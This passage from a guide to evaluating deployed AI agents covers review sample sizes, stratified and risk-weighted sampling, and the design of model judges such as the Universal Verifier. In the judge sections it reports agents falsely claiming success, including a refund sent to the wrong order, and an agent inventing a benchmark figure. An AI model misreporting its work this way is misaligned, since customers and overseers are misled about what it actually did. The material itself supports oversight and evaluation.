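Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n reviews without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no trial participant had it, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

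If 300 reviews turn up no failures, they support the claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299. They don't support "under 0.1%", which needs about 3,000 clean reviews, or "never". The rule of three puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided Wilson interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for the same 300 reviews is higher, at 1.3%.

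*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the exact formula to work out how many of an agent's actions a person should approve before the agent may act alone. The software it describes uses a default of ten, which the paper criticises. After ten approvals with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 approvals with no failures, 5% takes 59, 2% takes 149 and 0.5% takes 598.

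The 25.9% means that ten trials can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The chance that the eleventh action will fail is a different figure, which the same paper puts at about 8% if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand.

A single failure sharply raises the number of reviews needed. To show a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs 299 reviews with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning, uses a looser standard of 5% at 90% confidence and reports needing 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. The shop has to choose its sample size in advance, because adding reviews after each failure until the sample passes makes the true confidence lower than stated.

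Requiring zero failures also rejects good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has half the failure rate allowed by the 1% standard, but only a 22% chance of having no failures in 300 reviews. A team that wants to approve such an agent reliably should plan a larger sample and allow for a few failures.

All of this depends on reviewers noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a finding of zero harms. If the shop's reviewers miss one failure in five, 300 reviews that find no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1.25%.

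### This week's conversations and next month's

In the first stage of its rollout, the shop gives the new version 1% of traffic, or 200 conversations a week. Reviewers can read all of them in about 33 hours. If they find no failures, the failure rate for that stage is exactly zero, with no sampling error, because they read every conversation.

But the shop wants to know whether to give the new version more traffic, and that depends on conversations that haven't happened yet. For this purpose, the 200 conversations are a sample of everything customers might ask and the agent might do. Miller likewise treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". The rule of three therefore still applies, and after 200 clean conversations the future failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 300 failures a week at full traffic.

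The finite-population correction is the adjustment for having read a large part of a fixed set. It multiplies the standard error by

√((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

where N is the size of the whole set. When n equals N, the correction is zero. For 1,100 reviews out of 20,000 it is 0.97, which hardly changes anything, and this is why a sample of 1,100 is about as precise for 20,000 conversations as for 20 million. For 1,100 out of 2,000 it is 0.67, and the one-point margin shrinks to 0.67 points.

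The shop should use the correction for questions about a fixed set, such as how many of last week's customers got a wrong refund and are owed money, but not for predicting how an agent will do in future. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks. Scores on a fixed set of tasks are no longer random once every outcome is known, but conclusions about a wider population of tasks remain uncertain.

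Even the 1.5% limit assumes that future traffic resembles the 200 conversations. Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of requests sets no limit for a different mix unless something links the two. If the first stage included only customers who use the shop's app, it would provide little evidence about the website. *Scan the Skill* notes a similar problem with supervision: when a person approves each action, a clean record is partly evidence about the person. If shop staff watched the first 200 conversations and stepped in when needed, the clean result would show how the agent performs under supervision.

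The limit for the whole stage does not apply to refunds alone, for which the limit is much weaker. Only about ten of the 200 conversations would be refunds, and even if all ten went well, the refund failure rate could plausibly be as high as 25.9%. At the true refund failure rate of 12%, all ten would go well 28% of the time. This is the main reason to sample refunds at a higher rate.

### Telling two versions apart

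Comparing two versions takes many more reviews than setting a limit for one, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. The calculation needs a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, usually 80%. Power is the chance that the comparison will detect a difference of a given size if it really exists. For two separate samples of equal size, the number of reviews per version is:

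n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For failure rates of 3% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0766 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 reviews per version. Detecting a version that would cause 400 more failures a week at full traffic therefore takes 3,000 transcripts and 500 hours of reading.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Reviews per version |
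|---|---|
| 3% and 10% | about 190 |
| 3% and 5% | about 1,500 |
| 3% and 4% | about 5,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 |

Kaur calculated the last row for tests of harmful behaviour, where a laboratory may want to show that it has halved the rate of a rare problem. Finding no harmful behaviour in 299 prompts would support a claim that one model's rate is under 1%, but comparing two models reliably takes over fifteen times as many prompts for each.

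The first row shows that the 200 conversations from the 1% stage, compared with 200 from the old version, are enough to catch a new version that fails 10% of the time, although a stage this early can't confirm a modest improvement.

With 400 reviews per version, the shop would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 5%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the two versions perform the same. A significant result would make a true two-point difference look larger than it is, because at that sample size only an observed gap of about 2.7 points or more counts as significant.

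Miller shows that comparing two models takes fewer reviews when both answer the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so part of the noise cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. In an example where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Pairing doesn't work on live traffic, because each customer talks to only one version.

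*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size before any comparison, based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The shop could start by deciding how many extra failed conversations a week would make it cancel the release. If that number is 1,000, a few hundred reviews per version will be enough, but if it is 100, human review alone can't detect the difference at a reasonable cost.

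### What 50 or 100 reviews a week can do

One person can read about 50 transcripts in a working day, so reading 100 takes two days. Many teams can't spare more time than that each week, but a weekly failure rate based on so few transcripts is mostly noise. With 100 reviews a week, the shop's reviewers would find zero or one failure in about a fifth of weeks and five or more in about a sixth, even if the agent didn't change. On a chart, quality would seem to collapse and recover several times a year.

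The team can pool its reviews instead. Eleven weeks at 100 reviews a week give a margin of about one point, provided that the agent and the rubric stay the same throughout. A product that gets a new version every month won't meet that condition.

Small reviews are much better at finding kinds of failure. A fault that affects a share f of conversations will appear at least once in n reviews with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

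| How common the fault is | 50 reviews | 100 reviews | 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.3% | 14% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 33% |

Suppose that half of the shop's 120 failed refunds each week are refunds for the wrong order, like the kettle. They make up 0.3% of all conversations, so someone who reads 100 transcripts a week has about a one-in-four chance of finding one in a given week, and a 70% chance over four weeks. One example is enough to act on, because an engineer who has seen the kettle transcript can search the records for other refunds that don't match the complaint and write a test for the fault.

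A team with 50 reviews a week should therefore report what went wrong and either leave out the percentage or give it with its interval. The team will also miss most faults that affect one conversation in a thousand (the bottom row of the table), though each of these would still affect 20 customers a week at the shop's volume.

### Conversations that resemble each other

Every formula so far assumes that conversations succeed or fail independently, but some are related. A customer with an unusual account may hit the same fault four times in a week, and coding tasks from one repository (the collected files of one software project) share the same tools and quirks. If one of these cases fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so a sample of them contains less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

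The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sampled interactions per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. When ρ is 0, two interactions from the same group are no more alike than any other two, and when ρ is 1, all interactions in a group have the same result. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect.

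Suppose the shop assigns whole customers to the new version, so that nobody switches between agents mid-problem. The 200 first-stage conversations might then come from only 50 customers, four each. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the 200 conversations carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Using 105 in the rule of three raises the upper limit from 1.5% to nearly 3%. Kaur warns that this substitution is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. That model gives an upper limit of about 2.2%. Applying the same design effect to the comparison of two versions raises the number of reviews needed per version from 1,500 to about 2,850.

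The m in the formula counts the interactions in the sample. If the shop draws 400 conversations at random from 20,000, few of them will share a customer, even if most customers write several times a week. Shared customers become a problem when the shop picks a few customers and reads everything they wrote, or grades a whole stage that contains few customers.

The correlation varies greatly with the material. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two sets of test results. It was about 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem. Scores on 100 problems built from 10 templates varied more than three times as much as scores on 100 problems from 100 templates. The correlation was only about 0.03 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. But 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information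 as 26 tasks chosen at random, because even a small correlation adds up over 20 tasks from the same repository.

Qiu also found that results from a handful of earlier systems predicted the loss for a typical new system to within a few percent. The shop could therefore estimate ρ from past reviews before planning the next round.

After grading, an analyst can compute clustered standard errors. For every pair of results from the same group, this method multiplies together their deviations from the average score. If failures are concentrated in certain groups, the sum of these products is positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European law, uses the method because its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals.

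No such method can make up for having very few groups in the sample. Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. These intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the sample had two repositories and never when it had one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

Ignoring groups can also make equally good systems appear different. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight systems of exactly equal ability on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%, below the usual 5% limit. An analyst could not have spotted the problem from the results alone, without knowing which repository each task came from. When the shop deletes old transcripts, it should keep a random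 code for each customer with the grades so that it can still group them by customer.

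## Choosing which interactions to review

A simple random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about 20 refunds, too few to give a useful failure rate for them. Stratified sampling fixes this. The shop sorts its conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each at a rate it chooses for that group. It then weights the results so that the heavily sampled groups don't distort the overall failure rate.

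### Sorting conversations by what the agent could do

The most useful way to stratify an agent's interactions is by how much harm a mistake could cause. A bank might separate conversations where the agent could move money, a software company those where it could delete data, and a clinic those where it could give medical advice. The shop can use its existing categories of refunds, account changes and questions.

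The shop has to sort the conversations into strata before anyone grades them, using information that exists for every conversation. It is safer to sort by the customer's request and the tools available to the agent than by the log of tool calls, which records only what the agent did. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent never issues one, the log contains no refund call, and sorting by the log would put the conversation among the questions. A conversation that involves both a refund and a new address goes into the riskier stratum, so that each conversation belongs to exactly one.

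Conversations will sometimes end up in the wrong stratum. For example, a reviewer may open a conversation sorted as a question and find that the agent changed the customer's account. For the overall failure rate, that conversation should stay in its original stratum, because the shop sampled it at the rate for questions. Reviewers also notice missorted conversations mostly when something has gone wrong, so moving the ones they notice would remove failures from the stratum but leave missorted successes in it.

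A few strata are enough. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, cites the statistician William Cochran's advice to use no more than six or seven.

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

An interaction's inclusion probability is its chance of being chosen for review. Suppose the shop tilts its 400 reviews towards risk and reads 130 questions, 120 account changes and 150 refunds:

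| Stratum | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 130 of 16,000 | 0.8% | 123 |
| Account changes | 120 of 3,000 | 4% | 25 |
| Refunds | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 6.7 |

The weight is 1 divided by the inclusion probability. Each question that a reviewer reads represents 123 questions, while each refund represents fewer than seven. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of conversations:

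estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

Here N is the total number of conversations, πᵢ is the inclusion probability of conversation i, and yᵢ is 1 if the conversation failed and 0 if it succeeded. The sum runs over the reviewed conversations. The estimator is unbiased because a failed conversation enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then contributes 1/πᵢ to the sum, so it contributes 1 on average. This works only if every πᵢ is above zero, because no weighting can make up for a conversation that is never selected.

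Suppose the reviewers find 3 failed questions, 6 failed account changes and 18 failed refunds. The estimate is 3 × 123 + 6 × 25 + 18 × 6.7, or about 640 failures in 20,000 conversations, which is 3.2%. The true figure is 590. Nearly all of the difference comes from the questions, where reviewers happened to find 3 failures instead of the average of 2.6.

Without weights, the shop would overestimate the agent's failure rate because it reviewed so many refund conversations. Over many samples drawn this way, an average of 6.65% of the reviewed conversations would be failures, more than twice the true rate of 2.95%.

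The shop should store the inclusion probability with each grade rather than rely on someone remembering the sampling plan, because nobody could work it out from the grades alone. If the shop samples 15% of refunds until Wednesday and 5% after that, each early refund in the sample has a weight of 6.7 and each later one has a weight of 20.

The weights also need to change if reviewers don't finish. If they read only 100 of the 130 chosen questions, using the original weights would count the 30 unread ones as successes and understate the failures among questions by 23%. Liu corrects for this by dividing by the number actually reviewed in each stratum, which raises the weight of a question from 123 to 160. This assumes that the unread conversations fail as often as the others in their stratum. If reviewers put off the long and confusing ones, the estimate will still be too low.

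### How to divide 400 reviews

The standard error of a stratified estimate combines the errors from the separate strata:

SE = √( Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h )

W_h is the stratum's share of all conversations, p_h is its failure rate, and n_h is the number of reviews it gets. Questions matter most because they make up 80% of the traffic and the formula squares that share.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division that makes this standard error as small as possible:

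n_h = n × N_h S_h ÷ Σ N_k S_k

N_h is the number of conversations in the stratum, and S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) measures how much their grades vary. The formula follows from putting each review where it reduces error most. One more review in a stratum lowers the squared standard error by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first from the second improves the estimate. The best division therefore makes W_h S_h/n_h equal in every stratum, so n_h is proportional to N_h S_h.

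For the shop, N_h S_h is 16,000 × 0.140 = 2,240 for questions, 3,000 × 0.218 = 654 for account changes and 1,000 × 0.325 = 325 for refunds. Dividing 400 reviews in these proportions gives 278, 81 and 40, with one left over from rounding. The table compares this with other plans:

| Plan | Questions | Account changes | Refunds | Standard error, overall | Standard error, refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
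| Simple random | about 320 | about 60 | about 20 | 0.85 points | about 7.3 points |
| Proportional | 320 | 60 | 20 | 0.84 points | 7.3 points |
| Neyman | 278 | 81 | 40 | 0.81 points | 5.1 points |
| Mild tilt | 220 | 80 | 100 | 0.85 points | 3.2 points |
| Strong tilt | 130 | 120 | 150 | 1.04 points | 2.7 points |

Neyman allocation barely improves the overall estimate. Refunds fail six times as often as questions, but their grades vary only 2.3 times as much, so the shop samples them at only 2.3 times the rate. The shop also has to guess the failure rates in advance, though rough guesses are good enough. If it had expected 30% of refunds to fail instead of 12%, it would have moved about 14 reviews to refunds, and the overall standard error would still round to 0.81.

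With the strong tilt toward refunds, 400 reviews estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 267 chosen by simple random sampling, but the estimate for refunds improves. If the true rate for refunds is 12%, reviewing 150 of them instead of 20 reduces the standard error from 7.3 points to 2.7. The margin of error falls from 14 points either way, which is too wide to be of much use, to about five.

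The mild tilt is probably the best plan for most weeks. It gives the refund rate a standard error of 3.2 points and keeps the overall estimate as precise as it would be under simple random sampling. A shop that loses far more from a wrong refund than from a wrong answer might prefer the strong tilt.

Strong tilting has another drawback, which the table doesn't show. With only 130 questions in the sample, reviewers would find no failed questions in about 7% of weeks. The overall estimate would then drop to around 1.35%, and the textbook 95% interval would run from about 0.7% to 2.0%, well below the true rate. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube, where sampling fewer low-risk videos leaves even fewer violations to estimate the uncertainty from. A stratified version of the Wilson interval worked well there.

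### Measuring a rate and finding new faults

Teams also read transcripts to find faults that nobody has thought of. For this purpose, the shop can choose conversations in any way it likes, including on a hunch, because it isn't trying to estimate how common anything is. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several methods and the limits of each:

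| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Group similar conversations and read some from each group | The groups depend on which features the software compares |
| Read extreme cases, such as the slowest or longest | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
| Read conversations with low scores from a model judge | The judge favours faults it already knows how to find |
| Read conversations that users complained about | Users don't report every problem |

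All four could miss the kettle refund. Its wording resembles that of any other refund, its length is normal, the judge might pass it because of its confident ending, and the customer said thanks. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random transcripts in every batch, even when the aim is to find new faults.

Complaints are an especially poor guide to how common a problem is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. Across Pinterest's policies, this share was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Some users don't report forbidden content because they went looking for it.

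Conversations from a targeted search must be left out of the failure rate, like the extra transcripts read while drafting the rubric. Suppose the shop finds 12 failures in 400 random conversations and 40 more in 100 complaints. Pooling the two batches would give a failure rate of 10.4%, compared with 3% for the random conversations alone. The complaints are still useful because they may reveal a fault that belongs in the rubric. The shop can then measure how common that fault is in the next random sample.

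For *Harness-Bench* (2026), Yao, Tan and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. They annotated 6,864 runs to find out what went wrong. Of these, 6,188 came from two probability samples, 620 were successful runs added for comparison, and 56 filled gaps in the coverage of tasks and strata. They recorded each run's role, stratum and inclusion probability, and used only the probability samples to calculate error percentages.

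Those percentages are unweighted, however, and Yao and colleagues warn that they don't show how common each error is across the whole benchmark. For general tasks, they sampled 80 runs from each pair of model and harness, exactly 20 of which had earned full marks. Across all runs, the share with full marks varied from 17% to 36% between pairs. The samples therefore over-represent failed runs from strong pairs and under-represent those from weak ones, which makes the pairs look more alike than they are. An analyst can correct for this later because each run's probability of being sampled is on record.

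### Checking what the flags miss

Many teams review only flagged interactions. Suppose the shop flags complaints, repeat contacts and unusual refunds, which come to 1,000 conversations a week, and 250 of these are failures. Reviewers who read all 1,000 would find these 250 but miss the other 340 failures, which are among the 19,000 unflagged conversations. The failure count would also depend on the flags as much as on the agent. If the shop added a good new flag, it would find more failures and might conclude that the agent had got worse.

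Lawyers have an established way to check for this. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection, and software helps select them. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the elusion test, which takes a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or read. The share of relevant documents in this sample shows roughly how many the search missed.

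The shop can do the same with its unflagged conversations. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 19,000 and find 7 failures, the failure rate is 1.75%. Across all 19,000, that comes to about 330 failures, so the flags catch only about 43% of all failures. The estimate is rough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 160 to 680 missed failures, which means the flags catch somewhere between 27% and 61%. Even at 61%, they would miss more than a third. If the 400 reviews had turned up no failures, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at about 140 missed ones.

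ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample used alone can overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. Without that check, the calculation assumes that the count of relevant documents already found is correct. If 50 of the shop's 250 confirmed failures were actually good conversations that reviewers had graded too harshly, the flags would catch about 38% of failures.

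The people who check a search should also work independently of it. According to *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017), independent grading of a probability sample allows a fair comparison of search methods even when the human judgments are imperfect. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to compare software-assisted review with full manual review using a sample that doesn't favor either method. For the shop, this means mixing flagged and unflagged conversations and hiding the flags from the reviewers, who might otherwise expect every unflagged conversation to be fine.

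### Building risk scores into the sample

Flags can also help estimate the failure rate if the shop treats them as strata. It would sample flagged conversations at a higher rate than unflagged ones and weight the results from both. Neyman allocation would assign about 59 of the 400 reviews to flagged conversations and 341 to the rest, for an overall standard error of 0.74 points. This is lower than the 0.81 points from stratifying by conversation type, because the flags separate failures from successes more sharply. A model judge's verdicts can define strata in the same way.

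Pinterest goes further and gives each piece of content its own chance of selection. Each day, Dobi and colleagues compute a sampling weight for each item:

w = C × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, s is a risk score from a safety model, and γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. On each draw, that chance is the item's weight w divided by the sum of all the weights, and the final estimate weights the item by the inverse of that chance. The risk score is not used as a grade. A language model labels the chosen items, and people check a random sample of its labels.

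In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as a sample of the same size based on views alone. However, too strong a tilt makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. The sample then depended so heavily on a few items with very large weights that its effective size was only about 1% of the number reviewed.

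A poor risk score wastes reviews but doesn't bias the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score worse at recognising violations, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. This matters for agents because a score trained on an old version's mistakes may be much worse at predicting the mistakes of a new version.

YouTube had a similar reason to use risk scores. Random samples often contained no violations of the rarer policies, and Liu estimates that it takes about 100 violations to bring the relative error down to 20%. At the shop's failure rate, finding 100 failures by simple random sampling would take about 3,400 reviews.

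As a safeguard against bad scores, Liu also describes drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample without using the score. If the shop drew 80 of its 400 reviews from all traffic in this way, no conversation could have a weight above 250, five times its weight in a simple random sample. A failure in a supposedly safe conversation would then move the estimate by at most 1.25 points.

*Active Measurement* (2025) adds a feedback loop. A model predicts the value for each item, people label a sample that favours the most informative items, and the labels improve the model before the next draw. The estimate stays unbiased because each draw uses known probabilities. The method had lower error than the alternatives in several scientific measurement tasks.

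### How much careful selection gains over random choice

Gains as large as Pinterest's are not guaranteed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label, across 37 social science labelling tasks. The first chose texts at random, and the second chose those on which the language model had stated the lowest confidence. The third, called active sampling, trained a small model to predict where the language model was wrong and sampled texts in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% of the selection kept uniformly random.

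With the same number of human labels, the differences between the three methods were negligible. How the researchers used the labels mattered far more. When they analysed 100 human labels alone, they found effects that didn't exist about 10% of the time. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels, this happened 30% to 38% of the time. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, which may be why selecting by it gained little. The researchers were testing for differences between groups of texts, so their results don't rule out larger gains when the aim is to measure a rare failure.

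Choosing only the least confident cases also leaves the other cases with no chance of selection, so the results can't be weighted to represent all the interactions. Active sampling avoids this because its uniform share gives every case some chance of being chosen.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a different task, measuring how closely a model judge's scores follow human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets, measures the judge's agreement with several other models on each, and sends human reviewers the subset where that agreement is closest to its level on the full set. Across 75 combinations of judge, dataset and quality measured, with 5 to 50 human labels each, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection. The method also needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach the same error, and it did better than sampling stratified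 by the judge's scores.

The method is less dependable than these averages suggest. In a single trial, which is all that a team normally runs, it beat random selection only 53.8% of the time. Its advantage was largest with very few labels, and at 50 labels it beat random selection in fewer than half of the trials on two of the four measures of agreement. Unell and colleagues also accept some bias in exchange for lower average error, so the usual confidence interval formulas no longer apply. For a team that has to report a failure rate with its uncertainty, random selection within strata is safer.

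## Building a model judge for agent transcripts

People can read a few hundred of the shop's 20,000 weekly conversations, and a model judge can read the rest. The judge's accuracy depends on which language model it uses, what the shop gives it to read, and the order in which it works.

### What the judge reads and returns

For the kettle refund, the shop could give its judge five kinds of material:

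| Input | In the kettle refund | What the judge could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's messages about a broken blender | Good work on the wrong problem |
| Policy | The refund rules in force that week | A forbidden refund or a wrongful refusal |
| Actions | Two order lookups and a refund call | Steps that nobody asked for |
| Tool results | The details of both orders, then a success code | Facts that the agent misread or made up |
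| Final state | A $35 refund recorded against the kettle | Actions that had no effect, or the wrong one |

The judge should return a verdict (pass, fail or "cannot tell"), a score for each criterion, and the passage or record that supports each score. If the judge cites the refund call, for example, a reviewer can check the verdict in a minute instead of rereading the whole transcript. The shop should store the judge's model and prompt with every verdict, along with the rubric edition, because changing the model or prompt can change the score.

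A judge that sees only the agent's closing message can't catch a false claim of success, however capable its model is. The kettle conversation ends with a message that the refund is on its way, and so does a conversation in which the agent refunded the blender. The judge sees the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for passing one and failing the other. Most conversations that end this way are successes, so the sensible guess is to pass them all, including those with false claims.

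The agent's written reasoning has the same weakness, because it records what the agent intended or believed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that treats the agent's messages and reasoning as assertions. The judge can use them to decide where to look, but it counts a requirement as met only when the result, such as a saved file or a database record, has been observed.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

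The Universal Verifier, the judge that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, grades agents that work in a web browser, so much of its evidence consists of screenshots. It works in this order:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the user's task alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. The model scores the rubric using only the written record of the agent's actions.
3. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the software keeps the most relevant few for each.
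4. The model notes what those screenshots show, drops criteria that turned out not to apply, and corrects any false assumptions in the rubric.
5. The model scores the rubric again with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric has not already penalised.
7. The model decides the outcome grade.
8. The model labels each failure with one of 24 types and the step where it happened.

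A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, including one to rate each screenshot. The software can repeat the last scoring steps several times and take the median score and the majority verdict, which reduces random variation.

The two rounds of scoring help to catch invented facts. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The error is visible only in the screenshot, not in the written record.

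The judge needs to take more care when evidence is missing. It accepts an agent's report that a business has no online booking if no booking button appears on any page. But it fails an agent that names the top ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions, because the agent should have known to check the other.

The shop's judge would use tool results and account records instead of screenshots. For the blender, the rubric might require the agent to find the order the customer meant, refund the amount the policy allows, and tell the customer accurately what happened. From the chat alone, the agent appears to have met all three criteria. But the payment record shows the kettle's order number, so the refund criterion fails in the second round of scoring. The side-effect pass adds no further penalty because the rubric has already counted the misdirected refund.

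### Faults in rubrics written by models

Rosset and colleagues found that errors in the rubric carry into every later step, where they are hard to correct. One common error was adding a requirement that the user never stated. In one case, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville and then find songs by its performers. The first rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under a rubric limited to the request, it scored 5 out of 6, above the pass mark of 0.8. In the shop, a model might invent a rule that the agent must apologise or offer a replacement.

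Another fault was counting one error several times. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It should lose points for the choice but not again for looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly. The Universal Verifier therefore grades each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it had found so far. The run still fails on outcome because the user gets the wrong answer.

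Early versions of the judge wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and the model tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done. For example, a judge that had seen the kettle transcript might require the agent to "issue a refund and confirm it", which the agent did, while one that had seen only the customer's request would be more likely to write "refund the blender".

Sun and colleagues instead let their judge inspect the application before it writes the rubric. Otherwise, they argue, it may assume files or buttons that don't exist. To limit the risk of inspecting first, they allow only the user's instruction to create a mandatory requirement. If the judge finds the folder where an app stores its notes, for example, it can look for the note there but can't make that location an extra condition for success. However, when the judge has only a recording, it reviews the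 agent's steps before writing the rubric, which risks the fault that Rosset and colleagues describe.

The shop can avoid much of this trouble because its conversations are similar. People can approve one rubric for all refunds, and the model only has to fill in the details, such as which order the customer means. While doing this, it can see the request, the policy and the customer's orders, but not the agent's actions.

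### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two earlier ones for web agents. WebVoyager's judge sees screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge sees the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. Neither uses a rubric. The table shows outcome grades on 140 runs that Microsoft's own annotators had graded, with false passes as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful ones:

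| Judge | Language model | False passes | False fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

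The paper's headline compares the 1% false-pass rate in the bottom row with WebVoyager's 45% and WebJudge's 22%, but those two judges ran on older models. With GPT-5.2, they also pass few failed runs, although they then reject about half of the successful ones. Comparing judges that use the same model tests the design more fairly. The Universal Verifier's kappa is 0.15 to 0.31 higher in every such comparison, so its design improves agreement with people. The very low false-pass rate also depends on the model, because with GPT-4o the same design still passes more than a third of the failed runs.

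Rosset and colleagues estimate, from the history of their experiments, that better rubrics produced about half of the gain in kappa. They attribute the rest to the other choices combined and give no separate figure for each.

Neither of the paper's two test sets is fully independent of the judge. The developer tuned the judge over 32 experiments while measuring it on the same 140 runs. On a second set of 106 runs, the judge's false-pass rate was 8%, against 60% for WebVoyager and 40% for WebJudge with their original models, but the annotators saw the judge's verdicts before finalizing their grades (see the discussion of anchoring). The samples are also small. The reported rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 runs had failed. Even if a judge passed none of 59 failed runs, its true false-pass rate could plausibly be 5%.

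A judge's published accuracy may not hold for other tasks either. WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.70 on its own benchmark, where it used an earlier model, but only 0.31 and 0.13 on these two sets.

The Universal Verifier also fails about a third of the runs that people consider successful. This may be acceptable to a team choosing training examples for an agent, since discarding good runs is safer than keeping bad ones. It would work poorly for the shop, where 97% of conversations succeed. With a 32% false-fail rate and a 1% false-pass rate, the judge would report a success rate of 66%, and more than nine in ten of the conversations it failed would actually be successful. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.2 in scoring the same rubrics, the false-fail rate fell to 14% and the false-pass rate rose to 12%. GPT-5.1 had the highest kappa of any model tested, 0.74, and would be the better choice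 for the shop.

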